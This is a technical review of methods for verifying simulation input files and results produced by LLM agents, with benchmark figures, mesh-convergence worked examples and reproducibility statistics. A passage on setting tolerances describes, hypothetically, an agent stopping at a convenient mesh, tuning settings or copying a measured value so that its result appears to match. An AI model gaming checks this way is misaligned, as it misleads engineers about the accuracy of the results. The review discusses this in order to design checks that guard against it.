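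One exception was a violating input that gave the right answer. It described a stretched bar with an equivalent diffusion equation, which the verifier could not match to the requested problem. Two other inputs passed every check but were off by about 100%. Their equations were right, but both their meshes and the reference meshes were far too coarse for a reaction layer about 0.3 mm thick, and the verifier does not assess the mesh.

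These rates are for first drafts, and the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off. A current agent that can reason, consult documentation and revise its work may do much better.

### What repair adds

Song and colleagues gave seven models one chance to correct their own input files under each of three conditions: with an instruction to check their work, with the solver's log, or with the verifier's report. Each model started from the same file all three times. The verifier's report compared the file with the model's own contract, because a real user would have no expert reference.

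The solver's log made little difference to whether the file described the right problem. Across the five GPT models, it changed the average fidelity score by between −0.019 and +0.017. The test allowed only one repair, whereas a full agent loop would allow more.

Compared with the self-check, the verifier's report improved the scores of GPT-6 Sol and one small open model but significantly lowered those of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. Scores usually fell because the model had misread the request when it wrote its contract. The report then listed correct code as a violation, and the model changed the code to match its misreading. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which the report lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score. More of GPT-5.4's inputs ran after the report than after the self-check (143 against 138), so an execution check would have favoured the worse repairs.

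The researchers confirmed the cause by correcting the contracts in stages. GPT-5.4's average score was 0.811 before any repair, and these were its scores afterwards:

| Contract errors corrected | After self-check | After verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All that could be corrected | 0.826 | 0.864 |

Both repairs used the same corrected contract, but it helped the model much more when the verifier made the comparison. The verifier therefore gives useful feedback if someone can supply a correct specification.

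### Where the specification comes from

Even experts can get a specification wrong. In 34 of the 220 MooseBench references, Song and colleagues found reaction terms with the wrong sign, which turned decay into production or the reverse. They corrected the terms before calculating their results.

A literal comparison can also fail because of units. If an agent copied the water channel's pressure into its contract without dividing it by density, a verifier that compares values literally would reject the correct OpenFOAM file and accept a file with the same error.

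Requests also leave out details. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simulating flow through underground rock, described in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*. When it notices a gap in a request, it either asks the user or makes an assumption and logs it. They found that the log misses anything the simulator sets by default, because the agent never notices that there was a choice. In the membrane problem, for example, the request doesn't specify what happens at the left and right edges, and MOOSE seals them unless the file specifies otherwise.

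Lie and colleagues also had their agent rebuild a known model from increasingly abstract descriptions. Differences between the rebuilt models show which choices the description left open. An engineer could use the same method before a compute-intensive run, by having an agent build the case several times and comparing the input files.

### Solvers whose files do not list equations

The verifier's method needs an input language in which each statement corresponds to a known term. Song and colleagues suggest it could extend to FEniCS, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito, where users write the equations roughly term by term. It would be harder to apply to deal.II, whose users write code that assembles the equations.

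OpenFOAM would need a different approach, because its equations are in each solver's code rather than in the case files. Someone could record once which equations each solver uses, and a checker could then combine that record with the case files, which list the boundary conditions, fluid properties and starting values. If agents make the same kinds of mistakes in OpenFOAM as in MOOSE, comparing these listed values and conditions with the request could catch many of the mistakes without reconstructing any equations.

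### Letting fixed code build the input

Developers can have ordinary code write the parts of the input that are easy to get wrong, instead of checking what a model writes. *Reliability by Architecture* tested this on two carbon dioxide storage problems, with 20 attempts per version of the system. A model working without documentation produced a structurally valid input in 5 of the 20 attempts. With documentation and examples, it did so in all 20, but the system accepted none of the resulting simulations, even after ordinary code tidied the files. The typical faults were a wrong initial pressure and temperature, or well pressures that did not fit the surrounding rock. When ordinary code calculated those values from the request, the system accepted all 20. The researchers had developed their rules using the same two problems, so the result doesn't show how well the system would handle a new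 one.

The system also compares the input with the request, because physics checks can pass even when the simulation solves the wrong problem. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. During development, the model wrote inputs that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped. The mass balance was still correct, because the stored gas matched the amount injected. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock above the reservoir the permeability of the storage rock. The simulation finished and passed every physics check that applied.

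*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) gives the model even less control over the equations. The model fills in a form with the type of problem, materials, loads and requested outputs, and fixed code passes these to one of five templates written by people. The templates' results were within about 5% of known answers, and usually much closer. The main drawback is that someone has to write and test a new template for each new kind of physics.

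This design still depends on how the model interprets the request. In a test of 15 prompts, nine of the forms passed validation the first time and the rest passed after the model received error messages. But three of the prompts were deliberately invalid, and the system turned them into valid problems instead of rejecting them. A user could therefore receive a correct solution to a different problem from the one they submitted.

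*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) applies a similar division of work to OpenFOAM. The system recognises a few registered types of flow, such as a nozzle, each with its own case-building code and acceptance checks. The model proposes actions, but only the checks can accept a result. In a test with faults planted in the recorded evidence, a model judging alone accepted 12 of the 13 faults that the checks could detect, while the full system accepted none. The model's instructions also differed between the two set-ups. A fixed rule without a model reached the same verdicts as the full system.

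In one session, a user asked whether the result depended on the mesh. The model proposed accepting it, but nobody had set a limit on how much the result could change between meshes, so the system returned "inconclusive" rather than count an unresolved check as a pass.

Fixed code is safer for routine problems that its rules cover, because it leaves the model fewer ways to make a mistake. A verifier is more useful when the agent must write something new. With either, the person who made the request should approve the specification, including any defaults the software filled in, before the solver starts. This is much quicker than reviewing the input files because the specification is short. The membrane's contract has only four main entries, and the largest problem in MooseBench has ten terms and six boundary conditions.

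## Checking that the numerical results are acceptable

An input file can describe the right problem and still produce a wrong answer. Two of the MooseBench inputs passed all of the verifier's checks, but their results were off by about 100% because the mesh was too coarse. Engineers look for such errors with acceptance checks that long predate language models. Each check covers a limited set of errors, so a result can pass several and still be wrong.

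### Residuals, balances and bounds

The checks that take the least work use numbers the solver already prints, starting with the residuals. On a given mesh, the solver replaces the governing equations with a large set of algebraic equations, A·x = b, where x holds the unknown values in every cell. The residual is b − A·x.

A residual can be small long before the result has settled. Suppose each iteration removes 1% of the remaining error in a drag coefficient. If the coefficient changes by 0.0001 between iterations, it is still about 0.01 from its final value. Engineers therefore also monitor the quantity of interest. In their steady-flow tests, Yin and colleagues normally allow that quantity to vary by at most 2% over the last fifth of the record.

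Residuals also don't reveal mistakes made outside the solver's equations. *AutoFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) describes an agent that ran 110 test prompts without a fatal error. The paper's scoring formula gives up to 80% of its points for convergence and residuals, 5% for conservation of mass, and none for agreement with a known result. The paper acknowledges that a converged run can have an entirely wrong drag coefficient, for example because the agent misjudged the reference velocity. The coefficient is the drag force divided by ½ρU²A, where ρ is the fluid density, U is the reference velocity and A is a reference area. If the agent calculates the coefficient with a U that is 10% too low, the result is 23% too high, although the computed flow and its residuals are unchanged.

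Conservation checks are easy to pass because most flow solvers use finite-volume methods, in which whatever flows out of one cell flows into the next. Once the solver has converged, mass therefore balances almost exactly, even on a very coarse mesh. A failed check is still good evidence of a problem.

Boundedness checks look for impossible values, such as a negative density or a cell that is 110% water. They don't catch wrong values that are physically possible. Yin and colleagues accept water fractions between −0.001 and 1.001, which allows for small numerical errors. In one of their nozzle simulations, the solver stopped after computing a temperature of about −13,400 K. Smaller violations can be harder to find. For example, OpenFOAM's turbulence models replace negative turbulence energy with a small positive value and print a message, so the final field can pass the check even when the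 log shows repeated corrections.

### Problems with known answers

A simulation should match theory in simple cases where the answer is known. In the water channel, doubling the viscosity should halve the peak speed, and doubling the gap between the plates should quadruple it. These runs would reveal a viscosity setting that has no effect, but not a pressure in the wrong units, because all the speeds would be wrong by the same factor.

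For more complicated flows, engineers can compare results with published benchmark solutions. A common benchmark is the flow in a square box with a sliding lid, for which Ghia, Ghia and Shin published detailed speeds in 1982. Neelan and Seshaditya give this comparison as an example of what their agent lacks. Agreement with a benchmark supports only the parts of the model that the benchmark uses, so the sliding-lid flow does not test a combustion model.

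The method of manufactured solutions tests a program by choosing the answer first. For the water channel, it works like this:

1. Choose a smooth speed profile, such as u = U·sin(πy/H), with U = 0.001 m/s.
2. Substitute it into the equation for the flow. The force needed to produce this profile is −μ·d²u/dy² = (μUπ²/H²)·sin(πy/H), or about 0.099·sin(πy/H) newtons per cubic metre.
3. Give the program that force in place of the pressure difference, and compare its answer with the chosen profile.
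4. Repeat on finer meshes.

A standard second-order scheme gives speeds that are 0.83% too high with 10 cells across the gap, 0.21% with 20 and 0.05% with 40. Halving the cell size should divide the error of a second-order scheme by about four, as it does here. A programming mistake usually breaks that pattern. But this check tests only the program, so it won't detect an agent entering the wrong pressure when it sets up the real case.

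Such tests matter most when the agent writes its own solver. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) set language models 24 programming tasks of this kind. A program passed if it ran, its result was close enough to a reference solution, and the result became more accurate with smaller cells and time steps. For most of the commercial models, over 60% of programs ran, but only 14% of the best model's programs passed all three tests. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are far behind current ones.

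### Estimating the error from the mesh

A real case has no known answer, but engineers can estimate its mesh error by running it on several meshes. Suppose an agent computes a car's drag coefficient on three meshes, halving the cell size each time:

| Mesh | Drag coefficient | Change from previous mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.420 | |
| Medium | 0.405 | −0.015 |
| Fine | 0.400 | −0.005 |

The usual calculation assumes that the error is proportional to the cell size raised to a power p, called the order of convergence. The refinement factor r is 2.

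1. **Observed order.** The second change is a third of the first, so 2^p = 0.015/0.005 = 3, and p = ln 3/ln 2 = 1.585.
2. **Extrapolated value.** With infinitely small cells, the drag would be 0.400 − 0.005/(3 − 1) = 0.3975.
3. **Grid convergence index (GCI).** This is an estimate of the uncertainty in the fine-mesh result, which Patrick Roache proposed in 1994. It equals 1.25 × (0.005/0.400)/(3 − 1) = 0.0078, or about 0.8%. The factor of 1.25 is a safety margin, and engineers normally use a larger one when they have only two meshes.

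The agent could therefore report a drag coefficient of 0.400 with a mesh uncertainty of about 0.003. Several things would invalidate that estimate:

- The agent refined only part of the mesh, or changed the time step, turbulence model or wall treatment between runs.
- The values went up and then down, as in 0.420, 0.400, 0.405. The formula would then need the logarithm of a negative number.
- All three meshes were too coarse to capture an important feature, such as the point where the flow leaves the car's roof.
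- The flow was unsteady, and the agent averaged the drag over too short a time.
- One of the runs had not converged.

An unconverged run can make the estimate look better. If the agent stopped the fine run early, when the drag was still 0.403, the observed order would rise to 2.9 and the index would fall to 0.1%. The stated uncertainty would be eight times smaller, even though the result would be worse. An observed order of 2.9 is a warning sign, because a second-order scheme shouldn't converge that fast.

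Reports often add a check that the meshes are in the "asymptotic range", where the assumed power law holds. The check divides the index for the two coarser meshes by 2^p times the index for the two finer ones, and the ratio should be close to 1. Here it is 0.988. However, when p comes from the same three results, the ratio simplifies to 0.400/0.405, so any three similar drag values would pass. A fourth mesh would test the power law. If it holds, halving the cell size again should give a drag of about 0.3983.

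That fourth run would take much more computation. Halving the cell size in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. A time-dependent simulation usually also needs half the time step, which brings the increase to about 16 times. An agent with a limited budget therefore has a reason to skip the run. In CFD Forge, Oza and colleagues let the system's fixed validation code, rather than the language model, control mesh refinement.

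### Comparing the result with measurements

A mesh study can show that the computed drag is close to what the equations predict, but only an experiment can show whether the equations describe the car. ASME's V&V 20 standard, which covers fluid flow and heat transfer, compares the difference between simulation and measurement with the combined uncertainty from the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement:

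u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

Suppose a wind tunnel gives a drag of 0.385 ± 0.008, and uncertainty in the car's shape and speed adds ±0.005 to the simulated value. With the mesh uncertainty of 0.003, the combined uncertainty is about 0.010. The simulated value of 0.400 is 0.015 above the measurement, which is more than the combined uncertainty, so the model itself probably has an error. A finer mesh wouldn't remove this error, since even the extrapolated value is 0.0125 too high. If the measurement uncertainty were ±0.05, the simulation would agree with the measurement, but many inaccurate simulations would too.

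Some fields have agreed guidance and data for these comparisons. For wind around buildings, *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result for AI agents?* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites best-practice guidance from the European project COST 732 and from the Architectural Institute of Japan. Both sets of guidance cover the size of the simulated region, the mesh, the boundary conditions and convergence. The Japanese institute's projects also provide comparison data for single buildings and groups of buildings.

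### ExtFoamBench and its three tests

Yin and colleagues built some of these checks into ExtFoamBench, a set of 100 OpenFOAM tasks published in November 2026. It has ten families, including an aerofoil, a car, a rocket-style nozzle, a rising bubble and a stirred reactor. Each family consists of one basic case and nine variants, which might change the mesh, the turbulence model or the operating conditions. Every task has three tests:

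- **Execution completion:** the mesher, the solver and any other required programs finished as prescribed.
- **Numerical soundness:** the mesh, residuals, balances and bounds met fixed limits.
- **Quantity of interest:** the requested numbers were close enough to those from a hidden reference simulation. For the basic aerofoil case, the drag coefficient must be within 5% of the reference or within 0.0005, whichever is looser.

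They calculate two rates from these tests. The execution completion rate is the share of all assigned tasks that pass the first test, and the task acceptance rate is the share that pass all three. Unfinished runs count as failures in both.

| System | Completed, of 100 | Numerically sound | Quantity of interest acceptable | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
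| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

EasyFoam's completion rate was 72% and its acceptance rate was 6%. On the easier FoamBench tasks, 52 of EasyFoam's 123 completed runs (42%) passed all three tests, as did five of Foam-Agent's 75 (7%). ChatCFD completed far fewer runs, and 48% of those passed. A user who trusted every completed run on these tasks would therefore be wrong more than half the time with any of the three systems.

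On ExtFoamBench, 56 of EasyFoam's results were numerically sound but had an unacceptable quantity of interest. In 51 of them, the agent had extracted the requested numbers, but at least one number was too far from the reference.

Written guidance improved numerical soundness more than it improved the final answers. Yin and colleagues had a model revise EasyFoam's instructions based on earlier runs, then tested the new version on 57 tasks not used in the revision. Numerically sound results rose from 33 to 50, acceptable quantities of interest from 22 to 27, and accepted tasks from 18 to 27.

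The reference simulations limit what the acceptance rate can show. ExtFoamBench doesn't require a mesh study for most tasks, so an agent's result and the reference could share the same mesh error and still agree. Some rejected results may also be reasonable, if the task allows a different but equally competent set-up. For one task per family, Yin and colleagues repeated the reference simulation and also reran it with tighter solver tolerances, and all 20 of these runs passed. They did not report whether a different set-up would pass.

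### Reported and re-measured success rates

Oza and colleagues point out that most developers of OpenFOAM agents either count an error-free run as a success and score accuracy afterwards, or leave the judgement to a language model or a person. The table compares the developers' own results with those Yin and colleagues obtained for the same systems on FoamBench.

| System | Reported by its developers | Completed in the re-test | Accepted in the re-test |
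|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent | 88.2% of 110 tasks ran | 60% | 4% |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 86.9% pass rate on 13 tasks | 29% | 5% |
| ChatCFD | 82.1% of 315 cases ran, with 68.1% physical fidelity | 35% | 17% |

Foam-Agent's figure comes from *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025), which calls it a "success rate" in its summary but defines it as the share of cases that ran. A revised version of the earlier paper, *Foam-Agent* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025), uses the clearer term "execution success rate" and leaves checks on the results to future work. The agent stops as soon as a run finishes without an error.

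*MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition. To pass, a run had to satisfy a language model and then a person who judged whether the results were physically accurate and met the request. But the test had only 13 tasks with ten runs each, and six of the tasks asked for different outputs from the same flow. The choice of tasks can greatly affect the results. *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported an 85% pass rate for the first version on eight simulation tasks, but that version averaged only 2.1 points out of 7 on the 13 new tasks, which also required processing the results.

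ChatCFD's figures come from the summary by Qu and colleagues. They cover 205 cases from OpenFOAM's tutorials and wiki and 110 modified cases. The fidelity score combined checks on the conditions, the physical models and the features of the flow. *PhyNiKCE* (2026), which builds on ChatCFD, reports an accuracy of only about 30% for such agents on complex cases from research papers.

The reported and re-measured rates aren't directly comparable, for four reasons.

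Different criteria probably account for much of Foam-Agent's fall. Somasekharan and colleagues, who include Foam-Agent's developers, tested it on the same 110 basic tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Foam-Agent ran 83.6% of the tasks, but only 33.6% also came close enough to the reference. That drop involved neither a rival nor a new model. Yin and colleagues then applied other limits, including separate tests of numerical soundness.

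**A different language model** may help explain Foam-Agent's lower completion rate in the re-test, because Yin and colleagues ran every system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Yue and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, Foam-Agent's execution rate fell from 88.2% to 59.1%, and the lower figure is almost exactly its completion rate in the re-test. An older system may also work badly with a newer model if its developers wrote their prompts for a different one.

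MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 and the original FoamBench tests used OpenFOAM version 10, but the re-test used version 13, so Yin and colleagues had to adapt the older systems' tutorials, solver commands and file conventions. Any mistake in adapting them would lower those systems' scores.

Yin and colleagues tested competing systems that they knew less well than their own. Foam-Agent's developers were in the same position when they tested MetaOpenFOAM and measured execution rates of 55.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17.3% with GPT-4o. Neither group's results imply bad faith, since developers can easily run their own system well and unintentionally run someone else's poorly.

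Much of EasyFoam's lead may also come from the general coding agent it is built on. Yin and colleagues tested EasyFoam on half of the FoamBench tasks without its specialist instructions and repair procedure. This reduced version still completed 49 of 63 tasks, and 23 of its results (37%) were accepted, compared with 35 (56%) for the full system. Its acceptance rate was more than twice ChatCFD's rate on the whole benchmark.

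### Fixing the tolerances before the run

An acceptance rate depends on how much error the checks allow. Yin and colleagues rescored the same FoamBench outputs after halving and doubling the numerical and quantity-of-interest tolerances together:

| System | Accepted, tolerances halved | Original | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 43 | 52 | 62 |
| ChatCFD | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
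| Foam-Agent | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Depending on the tolerances, EasyFoam had between four and nine accepted tasks on ExtFoamBench, while the other systems had none. The ranking of the leading systems therefore stays the same, but EasyFoam's FoamBench rate varies from 34% to 49% with the tolerances. The tolerance on the quantity of interest had more effect than the one on numerical soundness.

The same percentage can also mean different things, depending on how the error is calculated. Somasekharan and colleagues accept a normalised mean squared error of up to 10%, which is less strict than it sounds because the formula squares the errors. If the water in a channel moved 30% too fast everywhere, this error would be 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%, and the result would pass. It would fail the rule that Yin and colleagues use for some velocity profiles, which allows an average error of 8%. When Somasekharan and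 colleagues tightened their limit to 1%, equivalent to a uniform speed error of 10%, Foam-Agent's success rate fell from 33.6% to 26.4%.

The person who needs the result should set the tolerance based on the decision the result will inform. If two car designs differ in drag by 3%, an uncertainty of 5% is too large to choose between them, though it may be acceptable for a rough estimate of fuel use. A percentage tolerance also needs an absolute minimum when the correct value is near zero. A symmetric aerofoil pointed straight into the wind has no lift, so any error in lift would be infinite as a percentage. For that case, Yin and colleagues allow an error of 0.001 in the lift coefficient.

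These limits have to be set before anyone sees the result, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The agent needs the requirements, such as a mesh uncertainty below 1%, but not the expected answer. Suppose the measured drag of the car in the mesh study were 0.405. The medium mesh would match it exactly, although the computed drag falls to about 0.3975 as the cells shrink. An agent given the measurement could stop at the medium mesh and report perfect agreement. It could also adjust other settings until the numbers matched, or copy the measured value.

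Yin and colleagues keep the reference files and values hidden while the agent works, and fix every tolerance before testing any system. Qu and colleagues do much the same in 30 urban wind tasks. Their agents can read the required conditions and numerical thresholds, but the reference results reach the machine only after the agent has stopped. Complete files and records earn up to 60 of the 100 points for each task, and the other 40 depend on the numbers. A basic agent scored at least 60 on 28 tasks, but earned any of the 40 numerical points on only six. A harness that checked the raw output during the work raised this to 17 tasks. However, some of the 40 points require only that the scorer can recalculate the results from the raw data, and only three tasks received full marks. Each agent attempted each task once.

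In ordinary engineering work, there is no reference answer for the new case, but an engineer can ask the agent to also run a similar case with a known result and withhold that result until both runs are finished. A hand estimate written down beforehand can serve the same purpose.

The checks also need to be tested. Yin and colleagues made one large physical change to a reference case in each family, such as reversing gravity, halving the speed of a pump's inflow or multiplying the viscosity by ten. Their checks rejected all ten altered cases. These changes are much larger than a 10% error in an inlet speed, so the test gives little idea of how well the checks catch subtle mistakes.

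### Discarding results after a repair

A result that passed before a repair may no longer describe the current case. In the mesh study, suppose the agent corrects the air speed after finishing the coarse and medium runs. It must repeat both, because an observed order calculated from two old values and one new one would be meaningless. EasyFoam, which returns to the earliest stage at fault, follows these rules:

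| Problem found | Stage to repeat first | Results to discard |
|---|---|---|
| Requested number is missing, but the computed fields exist | Post-processing | Extracted numbers |
| Simulated time is too short | Solver run | Affected fields and extracted numbers |
| Mesh or boundary condition is wrong | Writing the input | Affected inputs and everything computed from them |
| Task requirements conflict | Planning | Everything that depends on the changed requirement |

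The system also labels short trial runs and diagnostic runs separately, so that an agent can't use one as evidence that the full simulation finished.

Retrying the whole case after each failure is simpler than making targeted repairs, but it wastes computation and may not fix the cause. On the 63 FoamBench tasks, EasyFoam had 35 results accepted with targeted repairs and 32 with whole-case retries. The difference could be due to chance. The two setups also differed in how the agent diagnosed faults, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of discarding old results.

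## Repeating the work independently

An acceptance check covers one result from one run. The agent may still fail the same task on another run, or succeed only on its developers' computers. Checking for these problems requires repeating the work, and different ways of repeating it test different claims.

| Repetition | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the saved input files | The software runs to the end, and these files produce the reported number | Whether the files describe the right problem, and whether the agent would write them again |
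| Re-run by the same team | The agent would succeed again | Whether it needs that team's computers or unrecorded help |
| Re-run with a reworded task or a newer model | Success doesn't depend on one wording or one version of the model | Whether all the runs share a mistake |
| Re-run by outsiders | The agent would succeed again without its developers' help | Whether all the runs share a mistake |
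| Solution with a different solver or method | The result is accurate | Whether the agent would succeed again |

In the OpenFOAMGPT 2.0 paper, the same team did both the original and the repeated runs. Rerunning an agent's saved files gives some evidence about whether the agent did the work it reports. If the files produce a different number, the reported one probably did not come from them.

### Repetitions that agree on a wrong answer

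A replay can reproduce a wrong answer exactly. For example, the water channel files with the wrong inlet pressure give the same incorrect peak speed, 1 m/s, on every run.

Repeated runs can produce the same wrong answer. The basic agent that Park and colleagues tested made the same mistake in 99 of 100 scripts, so almost any two of its scripts would have shared it.

Repeating the simulation in a different solver helps only if the engineer starts from the original request. Converting the faulty OpenFOAM case for another program will carry over the wrong pressure and give 1 m/s again, whereas working from the request will give 0.001 m/s and reveal the error.

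### Failed repetitions of a sound result

Mesnard and Barba (2016), in *Reproducible and replicable CFD*, describe three years of attempts to repeat their own group's simulations of air flowing around a flying snake. The main finding was that the snake's body gets extra lift when it meets the air at 35 degrees, which wind-tunnel tests had already shown. They tried three other programs:

- With OpenFOAM, the average forces came within 3% of the original values.
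- With IBAMR, another group's research code, the average lift at 35 degrees came within 5%.
- With PetIBM, their own rewrite of the original code, the extra lift did not appear at the higher of the two Reynolds numbers they simulated.

The failure was surprising because PetIBM uses the same numerical method as the original. In the PetIBM runs, vortices behind the body merged partway through and the lift dropped. Moving the body by less than one grid cell's width delayed the drop from about 35 to about 50 time units. The researchers averaged the lift between 32 and 64 time units, so the delay changed the average.

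They then went back to the original code, but could no longer run it with the old version of a linear algebra library. With a newer version on newer hardware, the forces began to drift after about 60 time units. The average still matched because the drift started close to the end of the averaging period.

Most simulations are less sensitive than this one, and the programs agreed much better at smaller angles. But the case shows why a failed repetition is a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the first result. This applies even more when an agent repeats the work, because it writes new input files each time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will fail one re-run in ten, and that failure doesn't make the files from its earlier success wrong.

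### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The software then usually draws the next token at random. Lowering the temperature setting, T, favours the highest-scoring token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has four possible next actions. The most likely action has a probability of 45% at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. In an agent, one different token can change a command, and the command's output then affects everything the agent does next.

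At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but the output can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks. The same prompt can therefore produce different text when it runs in a batch than when it runs alone, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

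Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), identifies varying batch size as the main reason nearly all LLM services give varying output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

People who run a model on their own servers can use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Users of a commercial service rarely have that option. The provider can also update the model or its servers without changing the interface, so a re-run six months later may test a different model under the same name. Some services let users fix the random seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only a best effort at repeatable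 output. The web pages, manuals and search results that the agent reads can also change.

The solver also introduces variation. A parallel run splits the mesh among processors, so changing the number of processors changes the order of additions. Libraries may also define the residual differently and stop at different points for the same tolerance. These differences normally stay small in a steady flow, but in an unsteady one they can grow over thousands of time steps, as they did in the flow behind the snake.

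### Deciding what counts as the same result

Requiring identical output files is too strict for most simulations. For parallel flow simulations, *Julia for CFD* (2026), a survey of flow software in the Julia programming language, suggests comparing quantities such as total forces and conservation errors instead of every stored value.

An engineer can choose a tolerance for a replay by running the same files several times with different numbers of processors. The spread in the results shows how much variation comes from the arithmetic alone. In a well-converged steady case, the spread should be tiny, so a replay that differs by 1% needs an explanation.

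Two independent solutions can differ because each has its own numerical error. Suppose one solver gives a car's drag coefficient as 0.400 ± 0.003 and another gives 0.404 ± 0.004. The combined uncertainty is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005, and the results differ by only 0.004, so they agree. If the second solver gave 0.420, at least one result would have an error larger than its stated uncertainty. This comparison assumes that the errors are unrelated, which they may not be if both solvers use the same coarse mesh.

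As with an acceptance check, the tolerance must also suit the decision that the result will inform.

For unsteady flows, engineers usually compare averages, and they should choose the averaging period before seeing the results. Mesnard and Barba describe their period as reasonable but arbitrary, and say that accepting differences of 3% and 5% was a judgement call. Comparing the full history of the force also helps, and it revealed the drift that the average had hidden.

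### The chance of succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated runs. The chance that all k runs succeed is pass^k, and the chance that at least one does is pass@k. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent runs, the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 35%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@10) is almost 100%. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a design study in which every case must be right. A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which run succeeded, and silent errors make that difficult.

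Researchers estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), as in *AgentWorld* (2026), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), as in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Both estimates are right on average but very noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* gives an example in which eight of ten runs succeed and the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. One more success would have raised it to 20%. An agent whose true success rate is 80% has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the 2.2% is misleading on its own. Averaging over many tasks, or doing many more than k runs, reduces the noise.

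An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent with a 90% average might succeed nine times in ten on every task, or always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, pass^10 and pass@10 are both 90%, and repeating a failed task won't help. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

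*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of 15 models on two benchmarks. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half of the runs succeed, 0.64 if 90% do, and 1 if all or none do. The paper also compares success rates under the original instructions and reworded ones. Across 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

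*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage data analysis tasks. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents got all three attempts right on none of the tasks, and the best agent did so on only 11% of them. The same failures tended to recur, so further attempts would probably have helped little.

Few studies of simulation agents include enough repeats to calculate these measures. Of the 30 full runs of Park and colleagues' multi-agent system, 26 had no errors or only benign ones. If the three solvents they simulated count as one task, the estimated chance of ten such runs in a row is about 18%. Park and colleagues also cite a study in which human researchers simulated the same molecular system and got results that differed by more than statistical uncertainty, partly because they had chosen different procedures.

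### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., October 2026) tested whether agents can independently repeat other researchers' work. Each of its 93 tasks is based on a claim in a published paper, in fields from antenna design to materials science. Like PRBench, it gives the agent the paper but not the original code. The agent must build the simulation in software that researchers in the field use, such as Ansys HFSS or Quantum ESPRESSO, and submit files that regenerate the evidence with a single command. Time limits ranged from 4 to 72 hours.

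The evaluator then deletes every result the agent produced, restores the submitted files in a clean copy of the environment, cuts off the network and runs the command. Only evidence from this replay counts towards the 3,168 criteria, which cover three stages: modelling (the set-up), execution (the runs and their convergence) and validation (how the results are processed and whether they support the paper's claim).

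| | Average partial score | Tasks fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best agent | 59.08% | 13.98% | 72.72% | 69.35% | 52.76% |
| Average of ten agents | 49.26% | 8.60% | 62.73% | 61.83% | 42.91% |

A task counts as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. Validation was the weakest stage for every agent. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% for both modelling and execution, only 53 (17.4%) were full reproductions.

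One task required 39 variants of a simulation of a device that passes light into an optical chip. GPT-6 Astra's files replayed completely and earned full marks for execution. But they gave a coupling of only 0.0474 in one required case, and the submission scored 41.9% for validation. Other submissions failed because they relied on saved results that the evaluator had deleted.

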